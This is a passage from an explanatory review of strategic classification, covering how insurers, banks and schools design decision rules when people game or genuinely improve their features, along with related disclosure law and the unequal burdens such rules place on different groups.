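| Law School | 5.3%, 31 | 30.1%, 9 | 4.7%, 41 |
| ACS Income | 40.6%, 1,330 | 19.5%, 725 | 6.4%, 2,310 |
| Artificial | 36.6%, 148 | 21.1%, 35 | 6.3%, 192 |

On all five datasets, fewer people became qualified under the rule that assumes gaming than under the one that ignores responses. The rule that assumes gaming was more accurate on four of the datasets but far less accurate on the fifth, the Law School data. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares the best possible rules, whereas the experiment compared rules trained on limited data. One of the two outcomes was also much rarer than the other in the Law School data, and the researchers reweighted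 the cases to compensate.

In this model, the most accurate cut-off for a single score is never lower than the one chosen by ignoring people's responses, while Xie, Zuo and colleagues find that a lower one can be best. The two models differ in what happens to people who improve. In this model they stop exactly at the cut-off, so a low cut-off admits many people who are barely good enough, whereas in the other, anyone whose effort succeeds becomes fully qualified, wherever the cut-off is. Which model fits a decision-maker's situation depends on whether people who start to improve usually stop once they have done enough to pass.

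## Can a decision-maker learn what causes success from the way people respond?

The software company in the earlier hiring example could not tell from its records whether contributing to open-source projects builds skill. It could find out by announcing that contributions count and later checking whether the share of skilled applicants has risen. This is consistent with the theorem that designing good incentives requires causal knowledge, because changing the published rule is also an experiment that gives the company that knowledge.

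### When a feature gets credit for a hidden cause

Suppose a car insurer can't see how carefully people drive. Half of its 200 customers are careful and cost it $200 a year each in claims, while the others cost $1,200 each. Of the 100 who drive minivans, 80 are careful, because many are parents. Only 20 of the other 100 are careful. Minivan drivers therefore cost $400 a year on average and the others $1,000, so a regression on these records estimates that driving a minivan saves $600, even though it has no effect on claims. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, which means that the regression attributes the effect of a hidden cause to a visible feature that tends to accompany it.

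A $600 discount for minivans would match average costs if nobody responded to it. If everyone without a minivan switches to one, the insurer expects claims of $400 per customer but still pays $700, the same average as before the discount. The insurer can learn from this that minivans don't make people safer.

### Three aims, three procedures

Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, turn this idea into procedures for choosing a rule. In their model, a person with features x takes actions a, which change the features to x + Ma. The matrix M gives the effect of each action on every feature, visible or hidden. The outcome is

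y = ω*·(x + Ma) + noise,

where ω* contains the true effect of each feature. The decision-maker publishes weights ω on the visible features, and people want a high score but find each action harder the more of it they do. With the paper's quadratic cost, they take each action in proportion to what it adds to their score.

The paper's example is again a car insurer that can't see how defensively people drive. The table gives the effects on safety, with the last column calculated from the paper's numbers.

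| Feature rewarded | How drivers respond | Direct effect of the feature | Change in average safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning a car | Buy a new car and drive carefully to protect it | 0 | +2 |
| Driving a minivan | Drive no differently | 0 | 0 |
| Motorcycle licence | Learn to ride and become more reckless | +1 | −1 |

An insurer that wants better outcomes can find the right weights by trial.

1. Publish a rule with every weight at zero and record the average outcome.
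2. Reward one visible feature and record how much the average changes.
3. Do the same for each of the other visible features.
4. Publish weights in proportion to the changes.

Here the weights are 2, 0 and −1, so the insurer should reward car ownership and penalise motorcycle licences, even though a licence in itself makes people safer. The insurer doesn't need to know what actions people can take or which features it can't see, and it can run the trials at the same time on different groups.

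If the aim is accurate prediction, the error depends on how badly the rule fits people's original features and how badly it predicts the effect of their responses. Including minivan ownership helps the rule fit the original features because minivan owners tend to drive defensively. The procedure tries a series of rules and moves towards those with less error. Shavit and colleagues show that it works when the rule fitted to people who do not respond overestimates the benefit of responding, as the minivan discount did. An underestimate is harder to correct, because the decision-maker would have to raise the weights by unknown amounts.

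The procedure for the remaining aim, estimating ω*, requires every feature that affects the outcome to be visible. The decision-maker rewards features one at a time to see how people respond, then works out which single rule would make their features vary in the most informative way. After applying that rule, the decision-maker estimates ω* with an ordinary regression on the resulting data.

No single rule serves all three aims in the insurance example. Shavit and colleagues write that ω* serves all three once every feature is visible, but by their own formula it doesn't always improve outcomes the most. For example, attendance and study might affect a student's result equally, while the same reward changes study four times as much as attendance. If the squares of the weights must add up to 1, equal weights, as in ω*, raise the result by 3.54, while weighting study four times as heavily as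 attendance raises it by 4.12.

### Learning by refitting

A bank may not want to ignore most of an applicant's record while it tests one feature. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2020) shows that the bank can sometimes learn the features' true effects just by refitting its rule to all the data so far. In the paper's model, each person spends a fixed budget on whichever feature raises their score most per unit spent.

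In their example, a university's records show that school grades and the car an applicant's parents drive to the visit day both predict success. Suppose the grade and car scores are always equal and only grades matter. Weights of 0.4 on grades and 0.6 on cars then fit the records as well as weights of 1 and 0. If the university publishes 0.4 and 0.6, and everyone rents a car worth one extra point, the rule predicts a rise of 0.6 in success that doesn't happen. Only weights of 1 and 0 fit both the old data and the new.

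The university learns nothing from refitting about features that nobody changes. Suppose two features have true weights of 1 and 2, everyone starts at zero on both, and the first rule favours the feature with weight 1. Everyone raises only that feature, so any weight on the other fits the data. A common convention is to choose the smallest weights that fit, which gives the other feature a weight of zero. People then have no reason to change that feature, and the university never discovers that it matters more.

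Bechavod and colleagues avoid this by choosing, among the rules that fit equally well, one with a large weight on a feature people haven't yet changed. They prove that this leads people to try changing every feature and that the estimates approach the true effects. But the bank must then put a lot of weight on a feature it knows little about, which may be as hard to defend as testing one feature at a time. The proof also assumes that no hidden cause links features with outcomes once people's features are known.

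### The rule as an instrument

Hidden causes are common. For example, a student's family background can affect both school grades and college grades. In *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2021) account for hidden causes by treating the published rule as an instrumental variable. An instrumental variable shifts a suspected cause, affects the outcome only through that cause, and is unrelated to the hidden causes.

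Suppose a university judges applicants by school grades and randomly assigns them to a rule with a low or a high reward for grades. Under the high reward, the average school grade is 3.2 instead of 3.0, and the average grade later in college is 2.8 instead of 2.7. Both groups have the same mix of backgrounds, so the extra 0.2 in school grades must have caused the extra 0.1 in college grades, an effect of 0.5 per grade point. If the university judges several features, it needs rules that vary the rewards for them in different combinations. It then uses two-stage least squares, which combines estimates of how the features and the outcomes change with the rule.

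Harris and colleagues tested this on simulated applicants based on records of 1,000 students. They assumed that scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, had no effect on college grades, and that disadvantaged applicants started with lower scores and found it harder to improve. Ordinary regression wrongly estimated that 100 extra SAT points raised college grades by about 0.05 points, and more data didn't remove the error. The instrumental estimate approached the true value of zero over 5,000 rounds.

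The method fails if the university changes its rule because it expects stronger applicants, since the rule is then related to their backgrounds. It also fails if the rule changes hidden causes. In the insurance example, rewarding car ownership raises ownership by 1 and safety by 2, so an instrumental estimate would put the effect of owning a car at 2, although the true effect is zero. Harris and colleagues accept that Shavit and colleagues' model may suit car insurance better, while theirs suits admissions, where background is hard to change.

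### When refitting settles on the wrong rule

Refitting can also converge without finding either the true effects or the best rule. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study predictions that change the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower will default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. They call a rule stable if refitting it to the data it produces would leave it unchanged, and optimal if it has the smallest error of all rules when each is measured on the data it produces.

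One of their examples, put in terms of lending, has two groups of borrowers. If the bank predicts a 50% chance of repayment for everyone, 70% of the stronger group and 30% of the weaker group repay. Raising or lowering a group's prediction by one percentage point moves its repayment rate a quarter of a point in the same direction. If the bank keeps refitting its prediction to the observed repayment rate, the prediction for the stronger group rises to 70%, then 75%, then 76.25%, and settles at about 76.7%, where it matches the share who repay. But the optimal predictions are 90% for the stronger group and 10% for the weaker, although only 80% of the stronger group then repay. Their average squared error is 0.170, compared with 0.179 for the stable predictions. Extreme predictions make outcomes easier to predict, which here more than makes up for the exaggeration.

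A bank that refitted the optimal rule would end up with a different rule. Similarly, the weight of 0.68 in Frankel and Kartik's example is stable but not optimal.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges to a single stable rule if

εβ/γ < 1,

where ε measures how much people's data change when the rule changes, β how strongly a change in the data affects the fit, and γ how sharply the error rises away from the best fit. The distance from the stable rule shrinks by at least this factor each time. Under related conditions, the stable and optimal rules are also close together when people respond only a little. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, stress that they can otherwise be far apart, and give methods for finding the optimal rule directly. Bechavod and colleagues avoid the conflict because, in their model, the true weights predict accurately however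 people respond.

### Accuracy when only some features are causes

A decision-maker interested only in accuracy may want to keep non-causal features, because they carry information about causes it can't see. Horowitz and Rosenfeld show that causal and non-causal features create different problems when people change them. A non-causal feature loses some of its old meaning, but the decision-maker can work out how much from data on people who haven't responded. Changing a causal feature also changes people's outcomes, and may produce combinations of features that the decision-maker has never seen.

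The method estimates how outcomes will change and refits as new data arrive. One version favours rules that move people towards rarely seen combinations of features, to learn what happens there. The tests used real card-fraud and spam data but simulated how people responded and what outcomes followed. Net benefit, on a scale from −1 to 1, is what people gain from decisions minus what they spend on changing their features.

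| Rule | Accuracy, card fraud | Net benefit to people, card fraud | Accuracy, spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores responses | 66.7% | 0.25 | 75.4% |
| Refits each round | 75.8% | −0.06 | 77.2% |
| Assumes all change is gaming | 78.4% | −0.16 | 84.0% |
| Allows for changed outcomes | 86.6% | −0.48 | 92.4% |
| Also explores | 87.8% | −0.65 | 92.7% |

In the spam test, the researchers made one feature helpful in moderation and harmful in excess. The rule that treated every response as gaming, with no effect on outcomes, pushed people too far and made 7.2% of them unqualified. Its accuracy was 91.2% when calculated on the same assumption. In the card-fraud test, each more accurate rule left people worse off on average, even though the most accurate one moved 13.8% of them from unqualified to qualified.

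### What the experiments cost

Trials can also cause harm that continues after they end. The insurer's trial reward for motorcycle licences makes drivers less safe, and they keep their licences after the reward ends. Shavit and colleagues acknowledge that their procedures make decisions much less accurate during the trials. They recommend these procedures where outcomes are known quickly, as with short-term credit, and assume that each round involves new people.

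Smaller variations between rules are easier to defend, but the decision-maker learns less from them. By Harris and colleagues' formula, if the university halves the variance of the weights, it needs four times as many applicants for the same guarantee.

### Missing outcomes

All the learning procedures above need outcomes for everyone, but a bank never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), a study of résumé screening, had the same problem because the firm's past records included hiring outcomes only for people it had interviewed, not for others an algorithm would have chosen.

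Even with random assignment, a comparison between rules can be biased if the university sees college grades only for the students it admits, because a rule that rewards school grades more may admit a different mix of backgrounds. *Causal Strategic Learning with Competitive Selection* (2023) studies this bias when several decision-makers compete for the same people, but its main results assume that everyone responds to a given rule in the same way. *Strategic Apple Tasting* (2023) considers a decision-maker that learns only from positive decisions, while people change their features to get them. According to Podimata, its algorithms give people a reason to report their true features, and the algorithms' average loss compared with the best rule shrinks over time. The algorithms treat changes in features as gaming, so they don't show which changes would bring improvement.

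*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, October 2026) shows that refitting can go badly wrong when outcomes are missing. In its example, everyone would repay, but the bank's simple model can raise its rating of one group only by lowering its rating of the other. If the model slightly favours a group that makes up 10% of applicants at the start, the bank lends only to that group and sees them all repay. Refitting then makes the model favour them as strongly as it can, and the bank goes on rejecting the other 90%. With everyone's outcomes, the bank would have rated the groups equally and accepted all applicants.

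Valdrighi and colleagues suggest that the bank set a range for each rejected applicant's chance of repaying and fit its rule to a cautious estimate based on that range. They prove that this keeps the rule within a bounded distance of the stable one, and that the bound is tighter when the bank rejects fewer people or knows more about them. In simulated lending, the method did almost as well as refitting with every applicant's outcome. The method helps with missing outcomes, but it brings the bank close to a stable rule, which may not be optimal or reflect what causes repayment.

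### The reliance on straight lines

Shavit, Bechavod, Harris and their co-authors all assume that each extra unit of a feature has the same effect on the outcome. The spam test shows that this assumption can fail. A feature can help up to a point and then do harm, so a small trial can be a poor guide to the effect of a large reward. Harris and colleagues say that their method needs a non-linear version before it can be used in real settings, and that decision-makers should check whether people respond as the model assumes.

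*Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (Bong, November 2026) still uses linear effects and quadratic costs for its exact results. Bong considers a programme, such as help with building credit, that benefits some people and harms others, where applicants can game the entry rule without changing how much they would benefit. If the cost of gaming is the same for everyone, raising the cut-off, the usual remedy, lets the agency admit exactly those who would benefit. Bong warns that when the agency has to estimate the benefits from data, a higher cut-off may no longer keep out everyone the programme would harm.

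## Can a decision-maker disclose part of the rule, or give explanations instead?

Many decision-makers disclose only part of their rule. A bank may say which facts count, or tell a rejected applicant what she would have to change. The law often requires the bank to disclose something.

### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, states in *Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders using machine learning must still give the principal reasons for each refusal, however complex their technology. In a later circular, the CFPB (2023) stresses that these reasons must accurately describe the factors behind the decision, and points out that listing the main factors that lowered someone's credit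 score does not meet this duty.

The duty would remain if the CFPB withdrew the circulars, because they only interpret the Act and Regulation B. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, the duty also covers refusals of incomplete applications, though the lender may instead tell the applicant that she has a right to the reasons. An applicant who receives a reason such as "too much debt for your income" learns what to work on, but not how much debt to repay.

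European law can require more. In the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit.

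The Court of Justice of the EU held that people have a right to an explanation when a fully automated decision affects them significantly. The explanation must let them understand which of their data the company used and what principles it actually applied. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because people could not easily understand either. The Court suggested that telling someone how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

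A company can't refuse to explain just by claiming a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which must then decide case by case how much the applicant may see. The Court therefore ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever access would reveal a trade secret.

Neither the American nor the European duty amounts to publishing the rule, so decision-makers still have some choice about how much to reveal.

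### Telling people part of the truth

Ghalme and colleagues, who introduced the price of opacity, compared a fully published rule with a hidden one. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) also allows partial disclosure. In this model, everyone starts with the same belief about how likely each possible rule is. The decision-maker then names a set of rules that includes the true one. People rule out everything outside this set, keep the relative likelihoods of the remaining rules, and choose the feature change with the largest expected gain.

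Many kinds of statement can be modeled as naming a set of possible rules. For example, a lender that says it ignores collateral excludes every policy that uses it. An employer that tells candidates to expect questions on two topics excludes every interview on other topics.

One of the paper's examples, rescaled here to match the school example, shows how this can help. Each extra point costs an applicant 0.05, and admission is worth 1. All extra points come from gaming, and the true standard is again 60. Half of the applicants start at 54 and half at 62. The school uses a cut-off of 64, but applicants think it is 56 with probability 0.2, 64 with probability 0.1 and 68 with probability 0.7.

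| What the school says | Applicants at 54 | Applicants at 62 | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The cut-off is 64" | Go up to 64 and get in | Go up to 64 and get in | 50% |
| Nothing | Go up to 68 and get in | Go up to 68 and get in | 50% |
| "The cut-off is 56 or 64" | Go up to 56 and fail | Go up to 64 and get in | 100% |

Once the school has ruled out 68, applicants think that 56 is twice as likely as 64. For someone at 54, going up to 56 costs 0.1 and seems to offer a two-thirds chance of admission, for an expected gain of 0.57. Going up to 64 would make admission certain, but it costs 0.5, so the gain is only 0.50. Someone at 62 has already passed 56 and needs two more points to be sure of getting in.

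Partial release works better here than full release or silence because silence leaves applicants aiming too high, and the school can correct that without telling the weaker applicants where to stop. The school's statement is true, but it works by letting applicants believe that something false is possible. Applicants at 54 spend 0.1 and are not admitted, though they would have got in if they had known the cut-off.

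A school free to choose any cut-off could also make every decision correctly by publishing 75, which applicants at 54 can't reach. But applicants at 62 would then spend 0.65 each instead of 0.1. Partial release is more valuable when the school can't raise its cut-off, for example because the cut-off is already at the top of the scale.

If the extra points reflect real learning, partial release is the worst of the three options. Applicants at 54 stop at 56 and remain unqualified, whereas all of them would have qualified under either full publication or silence. Cohen and colleagues treat every change as gaming, so their results don't cover this case.

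### Announcing a range

The school could also announce a range for the cut-off. Suppose, as in the original school example, that ten applicants start at each score from 0 to 100. The cut-off is 70, but applicants think it is equally likely to be anywhere from 68 to 86. To them, each extra point within that range seems to raise the chance of admission by 1/18, which is more than the 0.05 it costs, so anyone who responds at all raises their score to 86.

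If the school says nothing, applicants who start below 66 don't try, and the school rejects 60 qualified people. If it publishes the cut-off of 70, 100 unqualified people get in. If it says the cut-off is between 68 and 80, everyone who starts at 60 or more aims for 80 and nobody else does, so the school makes no mistakes. However, publishing a cut-off of 80 would have had the same effect and required the same effort from applicants.

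When the range people have in mind is more than 20 points wide, they expect an extra point to add less than 0.05 to their chance of admission, so nobody responds. Saying nothing then has the same effect as a secret rule that nobody tries to guess. It stops gaming, but it would also stop real learning.

Cohen and colleagues give a formula for the best range when people think every cut-off in an interval is equally likely. For n separate cut-offs that people think equally likely, they give an algorithm whose running time grows with n³. With arbitrary beliefs, the problem is NP-hard. In the proof, the school has to choose which false cut-offs people will still consider possible so that their probabilities add up to an exact total, and choosing numbers from a list to reach a given total is a well-known hard problem.

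The best choice also depends on which mistakes matter. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for a single score with a cut-off at or above the true standard, no truthful statement leads to fewer rejections of qualified people than full publication does. Silence never leads to more acceptances of unqualified people than full publication does.

These results assume that the school knows what applicants believe and that all applicants believe the same thing, although some groups may know much more than others. They also assume that applicants don't infer anything from the school's choice of what to disclose. An applicant who wondered why the school had ruled out 68 but not 56 might guess the cut-off. Even applicants who don't make such guesses may find it too hard to work out their best response. The number of combinations they may have to consider grows exponentially with the number of possible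 rules, although linear rules with few features are easier.

### One suggestion for each rejected applicant

A bank can avoid much of this guesswork by telling each rejected applicant one change that would have led to approval, such as having 20% less card debt. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. It resembles what the Court of Justice of the EU suggested, although describing a single change may not always meet the judgment's requirements.

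Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020), in *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, work out which explanations earn a bank the most profit.

1. The bank chooses up to k sets of features that its policy is certain to accept.
2. It shows each rejected applicant one of them.
3. The applicant makes the change if the improved chance of a loan is worth at least what the change costs, and otherwise stays put.

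Applicants know nothing else about the policy or about the suggestions other people receive. If several suggestions are worth following, the bank shows the one that gives the applicant the highest chance of repaying. As in the earlier work by Tsirtsis and colleagues, P(y=1|x) stays fixed, so every change is real improvement.

The limit k is a compromise between transparency and protecting trade secrets. Without it, someone could pose as many different applicants and reconstruct the whole policy from the replies.

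Finding the best k explanations for a given policy is NP-hard. The proof uses the set cover problem, which is to decide whether k sets from a list can together contain every item. Each item becomes a group of rejected applicants, and each set becomes an explanation that only the groups in that set can follow. The bank earns the maximum profit only if every group can follow at least one of its k explanations.

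A simple greedy method still does reasonably well. It starts with no explanations and repeatedly adds the one that raises profit most. Suppose a bank can give two of three explanations, A, B and C, and earns the same profit from every applicant who follows one. Sixty applicants would follow A, 50 would follow B and 50 would follow C. No applicant would follow both B and C, but 30 of B's applicants and 30 of C's would also follow A. The greedy method picks A and then B or C, which reaches 80 applicants, although B and C together would have reached 100.

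Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that a bank using the method always earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible profit. The guarantee holds because adding an explanation never lowers profit, and each added explanation raises profit by less when the bank already gives more of them.

### Choosing the policy as well

The bank can earn more by designing its policy and explanations together. Once it has fixed the explanations, the best policy is easy to find. The bank rejects anyone who could reach a better set of features by following an explanation, even if lending to them now would be profitable. It accepts everyone else who is worth lending to, and it doesn't need to make any decisions at random.

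Showing applicants only their own explanations can beat the best published rule. In the earlier three-group example with additive costs, the bank had to reject three in ten of the bottom group to stop the middle group from joining it. With individual explanations, the bank can accept the whole bottom group, reject the middle group and tell the middle group how to reach the top. Its calculated earnings rise from 0.555 to 0.60. But this works only until people in the middle group learn that the bank accepts applicants less likely to repay than they are.

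In the original version of that example, explanations earn the bank 0.63, compared with 0.66 from the published lottery. The lottery gets both lower groups to move up, which the bank can't do with explanations. If it tells the bottom group to reach the middle, it has to accept everyone there, so the middle group has no reason to move up.

For the same reason, an extra explanation can lower profit when the bank also chooses the policy, so the greedy method loses its guarantee. With a randomised version, which picks at each step from the k most promising explanations, the bank earns on average at least 1/e (about 37%) of the best possible profit.

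Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez tested both methods on the records of 30,000 credit-card holders used in the earlier work and on about 1.27 million loans from the American lender LendingClub. They allowed 160 explanations for the 3,200 sets of features in the card data, and 20 for the 400 sets in the loan data. Both methods earned the decision-maker more than giving no explanations or suggesting the easiest changes. Choosing the policy along with the explanations helped most when people could change easily. In the card data, explanations alone led few people to improve, partly because nobody can erase a record of late payments.

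The combined method kept a clear advantage when many applicants also saw someone else's explanation. In a separate test with 32 explanations, the greedy method gave none to people over 60 because it favoured the larger age groups. A quota for each age group spread the improvement more evenly, and the method still guarantees at least half of the best possible profit. As in the earlier tests, the responses were simulated.

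One card holder in the data, a student under 25, had a 16% risk of default. The suggestion easiest for her to follow was to cut her monthly bill by about $150 and limit high spending to two months in six, which would lower the risk to 13%. The greedy method instead suggested cutting the bill by about $400 and limiting high spending to one month in six, which would lower the risk to 11%.

In the model, the applicant would gain more from the easier change, and she follows the harder suggestion only because the bank doesn't tell her about the easier one. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez argue that the harder change is likely to leave her better off in the long run. They may be right, but their model doesn't include that benefit. A bank that chooses explanations to maximize profit can ask for almost any change that costs the applicant less than the loan is worth to her.

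### Advice that raises the qualification

A change that reverses a decision may not make the person better qualified. Suppose a hospital uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. A visitor with a cough could get in by taking cough drops, but she would be just as infectious. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, object that ordinary counterfactual explanations can recommend this kind of gaming. More advanced methods that account for how features affect one another can also recommend it if they aim only at acceptance.

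They propose recommending the cheapest action that is likely to make the person qualified. For someone with features x, the method finds the action a that solves

minimise cost(a, x)

subject to P(y = 1 after the action | do(a), x) ≥ τ,

where do(a) means that the person actually takes the action, and τ is the required probability of success, such as 0.95. Only changes to causes of y can raise this probability, so the method would recommend a vaccination but never cough drops.

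Calculating the probability for one individual requires the full equations that link causes to effects. If only the causal graph is known and there are no hidden common causes, the method can estimate the probability for a group of people who share the features that the action doesn't affect. If the action is vaccination, that group might be everyone in the same postcode.

The decision-maker also has to recognise the improvement. If its average prediction for people who follow the advice equals their true chance of being qualified, and it accepts everyone whose predicted chance is above t, then it accepts them with a probability of at least

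(τ − t)/(1 − t).

With τ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, at least 90% of people must be accepted for the average prediction to reach 0.95, because rejected people have predictions of at most 0.5 and accepted people have predictions of at most 1. An ordinary accurate model meets the condition for the group version of the method. The individual version needs a model that also accounts for people's features before they acted.

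König and colleagues tested the method on simulated people, including programmers applying for a senior job. In that simulation, degrees and experience build skill, while activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, only reflects it. The table compares ordinary explanations, individual advice on how to be accepted, and individual advice on how to improve. Both kinds of advice aimed to succeed with a probability of 95%.

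| Advice | Became skilled | Accepted | Accepted by similar models | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary explanation | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.34 |
| Aims at acceptance | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.11 |
| Aims at improvement | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |

The first two kinds of advice told people to polish their GitHub profiles, and the third told them to get a degree or more experience. The fourth column gives the share of applicants whom other models, trained on the same data and about equally accurate, would have accepted. This share matters because firms regularly retrain their models. A firm that promises to accept applicants who follow advice that brings no improvement commits itself to wrong decisions, but without such a promise, applicants may follow the advice and still be rejected.

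Following ordinary explanations may not make people qualified, even when every feature is a cause of the outcome. In another simulation, where all the features were causal, only 41% of the people who followed ordinary explanations became qualified, because the advice moved them just past the point where the model gave them a 50% chance of being qualified. Of those who followed improvement-focused advice with a 95% target, 95% became qualified.

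The simulation has everyone follow the advice, but the gap between the assumed costs of 0.11 and 11.23 suggests that some people might not. A programmer who knew that GitHub activity would be enough might ignore the suggestion to get a degree. König and colleagues change the advice instead of the rule because features that people can game often predict well, and removing them would make the rule less accurate. Their approach works best when applicants don't know about the easier route, or when the decision-maker can tell how applicants changed their features.

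It also requires causal knowledge. König and colleagues gave their method the correct causal model in every test and acknowledge that such models are rarely available in practice.

Useful advice can also leave out the reason for a refusal. If a model rates someone as a high Covid risk because of a chance association with her country of origin, advice to get vaccinated may help her get in next time, but she won't learn from it that the decision was unfair. König and colleagues recommend also giving such people explanations they can use to challenge the decision. In Europe the law may require this, because the Court of Justice of the EU based the right to an explanation on people's right to contest automated decisions, not on any right to learn how to improve.

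## Who bears the cost of a rule that rewards effort?

When the school raises its cut-off from 60 to 80 to keep out applicants who game the test, it passes part of the cost to people who were qualified from the start. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) object that earlier work judged rules only by how well they served the decision-maker. They measure the effect on everyone else by the social burden of a rule f,

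B₊(f) = E[min c(x, x′) | y = 1],

where the minimum is over all the features x′ that f accepts. This is the average, among qualified people, of the least each would have to pay to be accepted. Anyone the rule already accepts counts as zero. Someone who would give up rather than pay still counts at the full price, so the measure doesn't depend on what people actually do.

In the school example, raising the cut-off from 60 to 70 keeps out 100 of the 200 unqualified people and increases the burden from zero to 0.07 of the value of a place. Raising it to 80 keeps out the other 100 and increases the burden to 0.26. The second increase keeps out as many unqualified people as the first but adds nearly three times the burden, because more people have to raise their scores, and by larger amounts.

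Milli and colleagues prove that this conflict holds whenever costs are outcome-monotonic and changing people's features doesn't change whether they are qualified. As the cut-off rises, accuracy increases and then falls, while the burden never falls. Any rule more accurate than the one that ignores people's responses therefore imposes a heavier burden. They suggest that many decision-makers should choose a cut-off between that rule's and the most accurate one. After a natural disaster, for example, people who need aid may find it very hard to change their recorded features, but false claims use up aid that others need.

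### Unequal burdens

The burden can also fall more heavily on one group than another. Milli and colleagues call this difference the social gap and prove that, in two situations, it widens as the cut-off rises.

In one, qualified members of group B tend to have worse features than qualified members of group A. Suppose an employer counts grammatical mistakes in job applications as a sign of carelessness. A careful applicant who isn't a native speaker may make as many mistakes as a careless one who is, so she starts further from the cut-off than an equally careful native speaker. (The proof covers common kinds of cost, including a flat charge per point.)

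In the other case, the groups have the same features but every change costs group B κ times as much. The social gap is κ − 1 times the burden on group A, so the two rise together. As an example of unequal costs, Milli and colleagues cite research on universities that gave new mothers and fathers an extra year to qualify for tenure. The gap between men's and women's tenure rates grew, and the suggested reason is that women did more childcare and so had less time for research.

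They illustrate both situations with 301,536 American credit scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where lenders typically require 58 for their best rates. A borrower counts as defaulting if she was at least 90 days late on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. If each extra point costs everyone the same, the social gap widens as the lender raises its cut-off, and it widens faster if points cost Black borrowers more. The scores and repayments are real but the costs are assumed, so the exercise is good evidence that the groups start with different scores, but it provides no evidence about the size of the burden.

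### Two groups and one cut-off

A decision-maker that knew each group's costs could set a separate cut-off for each, but it usually cannot treat people differently by race or sex. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) study what happens when two groups face the same rule and any changes people make are gaming rather than real improvement.

Suppose the school has five applicants from each group at every score from 0 to 100, and the true standard is 60 for both groups. An extra point costs 0.05 in group A and 0.10 in group B, so applicants can add up to 20 points in group A but only 10 in group B. A cut-off of 80 would therefore sort group A perfectly, and a cut-off of 70 would do the same for group B.

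| Cut-off | Unqualified people admitted from A | Qualified people rejected from B | Burden on A | Burden on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 75 | 25 | 25 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 80 | 0 | 50 | 0.26 | 0.51 |

The school makes 50 mistakes at any cut-off between 70 and 80, and all of them favour group A. Hu and colleagues prove that the mistakes favour group A at any sensible cut-off. A cut-off below 70 would admit unqualified people from both groups without admitting any more qualified ones, and a cut-off above 80 would reject qualified people from both groups without rejecting any more unqualified ones. Within the range, the school can only choose how many unqualified people to admit from group A and how many qualified people to reject from group B.

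*Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) proposes the rule that minimises the highest group error rate. In this example, that rule is a cut-off of 75, which makes 25 mistakes in each group. The error rates are then equal, but the mistakes still help one group and hurt the other.

### A subsidy that helps only the school

One remedy is for the school to pay part of group B's costs. Suppose the school's cut-off is 70, and it starts paying half of what group B spends on extra points. Each extra point then costs either group 0.05, so the school can raise its cut-off to 80 and make no mistakes.

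No applicant gains from this scheme. In group B, everyone who started at 60 or more already got in. Someone who started at 65 used to pay 0.5 and now pays 0.75, even with the subsidy, because she has to raise her score by 15 points instead of 5. Group B's total spending rises from 27.5 to 52.5. In group A, the 50 unqualified people lose their places and the qualified ones have to raise their scores further. The school also spends 52.5, so the scheme is worthwhile for it if avoiding a mistake is worth slightly more to the school than a place is to an applicant.

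In an example from Hu and colleagues, some people who qualify for the subsidy also lose their places. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the decision-maker pays 44% of group B's costs while raising its cut-off from 0.398 to 0.546. Qualified members of group B with scores from 0.30 to 0.348 got in before the subsidy but no longer do. By calculation, someone at 0.35 still gets in but has to spend 99% of the value of acceptance, up from 47%.

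The harm comes from the higher cut-off, and Hu and colleagues point out that a conscientious decision-maker can avoid it by continuing to classify people as before. That would hurt the school, because if it kept the cut-off at 70 and paid the subsidy, it would admit another 50 unqualified people, this time from group B.

### When the effort is real

If the extra points reflect real learning, the school can keep its cut-off at 60. It then no longer has to trade accuracy against social burden, and the mistakes in opposite directions also disappear.

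The groups still end up unequal: both began with 205 qualified members, but 100 people in group A improve enough to meet the standard and 50 in group B do, which brings the totals to 305 and 255. Hu and colleagues warn that unequal access may be even more troubling when effort really improves people, because the resulting inequality can look justified. An employer who later compares these groups will find that members of group A are in fact more likely to be qualified.

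If a school wrongly suspects gaming and raises the cut-off to 75 as a precaution, it makes the inequality worse. In that case, 25 people in group A still become qualified but nobody in group B does, and the school rejects 25 members of group B who were already qualified.

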